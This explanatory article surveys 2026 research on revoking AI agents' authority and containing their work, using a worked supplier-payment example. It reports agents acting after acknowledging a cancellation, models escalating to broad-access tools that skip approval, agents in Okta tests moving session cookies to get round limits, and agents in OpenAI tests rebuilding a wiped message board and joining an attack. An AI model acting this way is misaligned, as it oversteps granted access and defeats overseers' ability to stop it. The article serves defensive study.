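An appointment in a database can't act, before or after someone deletes it. An agent that loses its access may already have started work on another company's servers, passed permissions to other agents and copied what it read into its notes. It may also respond to a refusal by trying another way. An accurate ledger of grants shows what the agent is allowed to do from now on, but not what will happen to that work, those permissions and those copies, or how the agent will respond to a refusal.

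An agent, like a stored record, can refer to something that no longer exists. An appointment may name a person whose row is gone, and an agent may hold a token, a folder name or a scheduled job for a missing resource. Somebody has to find these references and decide what to do with them, and the database rules are a sensible place to start. But a database can find every reference because they are all in its own tables. An agent's references may be in its notes or in a queue at a bank, and the agent may act on one before anybody finds it.

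In the invoice example, the supplier folder is gone by Wednesday evening. Friday's payment is still scheduled, the invoice agent's notes still contain the suppliers' account numbers, and the agent still has invoices to process.

### A request to stop

The company would probably begin by trying to cancel the payment agent's task. MCP has an operation for cancelling long-running tasks, and so does A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Zhu and Wang explain that neither protocol guarantees that a cancellation request will succeed. Under MCP, a task's recorded status may lag behind the work itself, and A2A requires only an attempt to cancel.

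A stronger promise would be hard to keep, because the work may be impossible to stop by the time a cancellation request arrives. If the bank's agent has only proposed a payment, the agent can drop it. Once the agent has accepted the task, the task may be in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have given credentials to helpers, and a task that is nearly finished may send the money before the cancellation arrives. Khan found a similar weakness in tests of agent frameworks, where some tools acted after the caller had been told of the cancellation.

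### Retiring the authority behind Friday's payment

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a shutdown protocol that collects evidence from every service an agent's work could have reached. It retires one source of authority at a time, without affecting work that relies on a different source.

Suppose the company registers the finance agent's grant and the procurement agent's grant as separate sources, each with a version number, and either one is enough. The payment agent scheduled Friday's payment under version 7 of the finance grant. When the company withdraws that grant on Tuesday, the protocol works as follows:

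1. The company's ledger marks version 7 as retired and moves the counter to 8. Nobody has any authority under version 8 until the company issues a new grant. The ledger also freezes two lists: the services involved, and the messages already sent under version 7.
2. From that moment, the ledger refuses to issue, extend or pass on any permission under version 7. The payment agent already has its permission, so it can still reach the bank.
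3. Each service installs a barrier at the point where it accepts actions. Once the bank's barrier is in place, the bank refuses any payment under version 7. For each payment it accepted earlier, it issues a receipt proving that the acceptance came first.
4. The company accounts for every message on the frozen list. Each must end in exactly one way: a known piece of work accepts it, a barrier rejects it, or it expires.
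5. Work that has independent support moves to that support. The system can switch Friday's payment to the procurement grant if that grant is current and the payment stays exactly the same. The payment agent needs a switch of its own, because it doesn't inherit the invoice agent's.
6. A verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts: finished, not finished, or cannot tell.

The bank uses its own log to decide what came before its barrier, so nobody has to compare the bank's clock with the company's. The fourth step is necessary because separate reports can all be true and still miss a payment in transit. The payment agent's server might report that it has nothing to send and then send a payment, and the bank might report an empty queue just before that payment arrives.

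The verifier returns "not finished" if it has evidence of any live work under the old grant, even if other evidence is missing. It returns "cannot tell" if it has no evidence of live work but is missing evidence from some service. Waiting alone never changes either verdict to "finished", so a company can't treat an hour without word from the bank as proof that the payment has stopped.

As with a gate, the result depends on whether the bank has already accepted Friday's payment. If the instruction arrives on Friday, the bank's barrier blocks it unless the payment has moved to the procurement grant. If the bank irrevocably accepted the instruction on Monday, the protocol counts the payment as accepted before the barrier, so the verdict can be "finished" on Tuesday even though the money leaves on Friday. A manager could easily misread that verdict, because "finished" means only that the old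 grant can't authorize anything new.

If the bank offers neither a barrier nor a way to list pending payments, the verdict correctly stays at "cannot tell", because the bank could give the company the same answers whether or not a payment is waiting.

#### The tests

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, all with the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, a worker process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The action took effect in both runs with only the cancellation, and in the one run where the ledger had retired the authority but the receiving service had no barrier. With a barrier, the service refused the same action in both runs. It also refused in two further runs, one after a restart and one with a process working from out-of-date information.

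A second, separately written program checked the records of all 17 cases and confirmed the results. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

The tests are small, and Zhu and Wang wrote the cases, the expected outcomes and both programs. Everything ran locally, with harmless records standing in for payments, and no bank, MCP server or A2A agent took part. The comparison supports the claim that the barrier stops a late action, since the worker scheduled the same action before the runs diverged. It doesn't show that outside services would install such barriers, which the protocol depends on.

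Zhu and Wang state that a "finished" verdict doesn't undo anything that happened before the barriers, so recovering a payment would require a separate request from someone with current authority. The verdict also doesn't mean that every process has stopped or that the suppliers have received what the company owes them, and it doesn't erase anything the agents have read.

### Agents that have already read the data

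Bad data can spread between agents even when no permissions pass between them. Suppose the company deleted the supplier folder because it contained false account numbers. The invoice agent may already have passed those numbers to the payment agent and to another agent that forecasts spending. Both have valid permissions for their own work, so stopping the invoice agent would not stop them from using the numbers.

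*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of spread in a smart-home system. A planning agent supplies a schedule once, at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users and sometimes switches a desk lamp. Its later answers draw on its memory of earlier ones. A separate automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule.

The researchers put an error in the schedule and raised an alarm 15 seconds after the assistant began work. In a typical run without containment, 15 of 81 tasks had used the faulty data by then and seven faulty lamp commands had gone out. Another 13 followed, the first 7.6 seconds later. In the researchers' other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions by the time of the alarm. Cancelling queued commands would have prevented almost nothing, because most of the harmful commands did not exist yet.

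When the alarm came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the schedule prevented any faulty lamp commands, and all 45 answers were correct. When the alarm came after the assistant had read it, blocking the schedule stopped none of the 13 remaining commands. Blocking every device command stopped all 13, but it also stopped the automation agent, which had done nothing wrong.

*AIRLOCK*'s system records which agents have read which outputs. After an alarm, it traces these records forward from the faulty item and blocks only the work it reaches this way. In the late-alarm test, it stopped all the remaining faulty lamp commands and left the automation agent running. Shutting down the assistant's whole team did equally well there, because by then every answer the assistant gave drew on the faulty schedule. In its other tests, the system preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy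 work than the other methods that blocked every faulty action.

The company could use the same kind of record on Wednesday to find which agents had received account numbers from the folder. But Zhan, Forough and colleagues assume that every message and read passes through their software and that agents don't adapt to evade it. An account number that someone pasted into an email would not appear in the record.

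### What stays in an agent's memory

SoundGate is not alone in releasing payments based on old notes. According to *Always-On Agents*, existing controls govern the credential and the tool call, but almost never the memory that led the agent to make the call.

*GateMem* (2026) tests what agents reveal after someone asks them to forget a detail. It simulates 91 series of conversations in hospitals, offices, schools and households, where several people share one agent. The series average 223 turns, during which people add facts, correct them, change who may see them and ask the agent to forget some. Of the 2,218 test questions, 763 concern details the agent was asked to forget.

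The agent fails a question if it reveals the deleted detail, confirms it or makes it possible to work out. Some are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a deleted instruction had been to ask for a particular manager after 6 p.m., where a plain "yes" would confirm the instruction. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each of three models failed. In the rows marked "full history", the model received the whole conversation. In the others, it received only the passages that seemed relevant in a simple search.

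| Model and memory | Medical | Office | Education | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | 2.3 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.4, search | 7.9 | 9.5 | 32.8 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history | 9.0 | 6.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, search | 9.0 | 10.8 | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, full history | 26.0 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, search | 64.4 | 61.3 | 65.0 | 60.3 |

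Models usually did better with the full history, although it contained everything they were supposed to forget. A likely reason is that the history also contained the request to forget, whereas a search can return the old fact without the later request. Dedicated memory systems didn't solve the problem either. One of them, Mem0, failed 54.8% of the medical questions when used with Llama 4 Maverick.

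A low failure rate can also mean that the agent remembers very little. With GPT-5.4 in the household setting, Mem0 failed only 9.2% of the questions about forgotten details, but it answered only 25.5% of the legitimate questions correctly.

GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample. The rates may still overstate how often deleted information escapes, because an agent also fails if it refuses to answer instead of replying that it has no such memory. However, the test is easier than Wednesday's situation because in *GateMem* someone asks the agent to forget. When an employee deletes the supplier folder, nobody tells the invoice agent, so it has no reason to stop using its notes.

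*GateMem* also examines only what the agent reveals. An agent could answer every question without revealing the supposedly deleted account numbers while they remained in its database, search index and summaries, where another program could read them.

### Notes that lose their source

An accurate note can also mislead the agent about what it may do. The note "Supplier 12 has a new account number" could come from the finance manager or from an unchecked email. If the note omits the source, the agent may treat the email as the manager's instruction.

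Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a source that can't authorize the later action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. For example, the agent is permitted to update a user's profile if she says she lives in Seattle, but not if only a third party reports it.

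The researchers first tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the claims that lacked authority, stored 8.2% with their limits intact, and stored 17.8% as if they had more authority than they did. About two-thirds of the stored claims had lost their limits. Claims lost their limits in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining combination stored none of the claims.

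The researchers then gave models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. When the memory didn't mention its source, the models took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of matching cases where the user had authorized it. The rates were unsurprisingly similar, because the memory looked the same in both cases.

When the memory's source was described in words, agents still took forbidden actions in 40.5% of cases. A separate label classifying the memory's authority reduced this to 5.8%, and using both reduced it to 2.7%. Labels worked better for some models than others, and GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 13.4% of cases when given both the description and the label.

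In the last test, software assigned the labels automatically and the agent worked from its own stored memories. Forbidden actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while permitted actions barely changed, from 139 to 140. This result comes from one selected combination of models. In the 70 cases the researchers had held back for testing, forbidden actions fell from 10 to none, but the true rate of forbidden actions could still be a few percent.

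None of these tests deletes a source, but their labels could be extended to handle deletion. The labels recorded only what kind of authority a memory had, so the company would have to add the supplier folder's permanent identifier and version to each note where the invoice agent stores an account number. If the folder disappeared, a program could then find those notes and block payments that relied on them.

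Summaries are harder because one sentence may combine several sources. Blocking the whole summary whenever one source disappears would be safe, but it could make the agent useless. Zhan, Guo and colleagues tried a similarly strict rule, giving every memory the most restrictive label of any source in the conversation. Forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, but so did permitted ones.

The company could instead rebuild the summary without the deleted source. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) supports this approach for permissions. In its tests, agents' memories created false authority when they included a permission nobody had granted or omitted a legitimate change, and other agents then acted on it. Rebuilding the memory from the original history made the agents safer and more useful, though it took more computing. On Wednesday, the company would also have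 to delete the false account numbers from the history before rebuilding, or they would return to the summary.

Approvals can outlast their purpose in the same way. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines systems that let an approval from one task cover matching actions in later tasks. If the system records only that someone approved the payment tool, an approval to pay one supplier could cover a payment to another. The paper also describes a stricter rule, under which the system reuses an approval only for the same resource and only when the current task justifies the action.

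Practitioners give conflicting advice about what to keep when retiring an AI agent. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity, then deactivating it but archiving its prompts and knowledge base so that it can be restored quickly if something breaks. Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight describes a clean-up that leaves almost no trace of the agent.

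The archive would keep the false account numbers, but the complete clean-up could destroy the only record of which payments used them. The company could delete the numbers but keep a log of which agents read the folder, when, and which payments followed.

### Telling everyone who received a copy

European law deals with a similar problem for personal data. When an organization erases personal data under the right to erasure in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The organization must also tell the person concerned who the recipients are, if that person asks.

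This resembles a cascade that follows copies of data instead of permissions. But it requires notice, which doesn't delete anything by itself. The rest of the regulation determines whether a recipient must erase its copy.

The article would rarely apply to a deletion like Wednesday's. A large supplier's account number is not usually personal data, although a self-employed supplier's may be. An employee clearing out duplicates is also not carrying out an erasure under the regulation. When the article does apply, the recipients are people and organizations. The bank that runs the payment agent could be a recipient, but the company's own invoice agent is software the company controls, so the company would have to clear that agent's notes as part of its own erasure.

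Even where the law doesn't require notice, the company would be sensible to tell the bank that it no longer trusts the account numbers, which it can do only if it knows the bank received them. The exception for disproportionate effort is understandable when data has passed through dozens of agents, but it would be a weak excuse for a company that could have logged those transfers and chose not to.

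### When a tool disappears

A deleted record can't react to its deletion, but the invoice agent has to respond when it can't find the folder. It should pause the payments that need the folder, report what happened and ask a person how to proceed. The report should include the exact error, the payments the agent has paused and any it has already sent on, since someone may need to contact the bank before Friday. Meanwhile, the agent can continue with work that doesn't need the folder.

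The agent can retry a failed read a few times, because a timeout may last only seconds. But it shouldn't use its notes to make payments, use another agent's copy or switch to a tool with broader access unless the company has approved that substitute. If the company deleted the folder because of fraud, any of these would defeat the purpose of deleting it.

The closest measurements come from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow access and three with unnecessarily broad access. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted how often a model used a broad tool within five turns while it still had an untried narrow one.

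Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small models, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Failures made a large difference even for the better models. In 48 of the 53 scenarios where GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too early, it had first tried at least one narrow tool.

The type of tool also mattered. Some of the broad tools skipped a validation or approval step, which would be especially serious for payments. In scenarios with these tools, the rate was 45.7% for Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, but 5.2% for GPT-5.2 and 0.9% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

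These results don't show what agents do when someone has withdrawn a tool. The errors were temporary, so retrying was a good response, whereas retrying a revoked tool achieves nothing. The models also had permission to use all six tools, so none of them was getting around a refusal. The test gave them no way to ask a person for help, so it can't show how often they would have done so.

#### Changing what agents do after a failure

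Training a model to refuse harmful requests did little to reduce its unnecessary use of broad tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such training method to two small models, and both became much better at refusing. The rate of unnecessary broad-tool use fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

Instructing agents to prefer narrow tools and retry before escalating helped, but less so after several failures. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better, reducing the rate at which Qwen3-8B unnecessarily used a broad tool from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities. A company would still not want an agent with that error rate to decide its own access to payments.

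In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. Adding each tool's level of access to its description reduced unnecessary use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the access information mainly delayed the switch to broad tools until the model had tried all the narrow ones.

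Combining the information with an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios a model completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the remaining scenarios, the model used a broad tool or did not finish the task.

There is less evidence about agents that look for a way around a restriction. In *Phishing the agent*, the identity company Okta describes its tests of agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for automating tasks. According to SC Media, some agents exceeded their instructions by using alternative tools, or tried to transfer session cookies to finish a task. SC Media doesn't report how often this happened, so its account shows only that such behavior is possible.

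The clearest real case of agents replacing a deleted resource is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Zhan, Forough and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal security tests used credentials they legitimately held for a shared package repository to build a message board there. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The case shows that wiping a resource is not enough if the next agents can still rebuild it. Because the agents that rebuilt the board were new, the case doesn't show how an agent responds when someone deletes a resource it is using.

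A gate can make the right response easier by returning an error message that includes the reason for the refusal and what to do next. The message could say that the company has withdrawn the folder, that retrying won't help and that the agent should contact the accounts department. The agent then wouldn't have to guess whether the problem was temporary. Some agents would still try another tool, so the gate should also block substitutes that the company hasn't approved.
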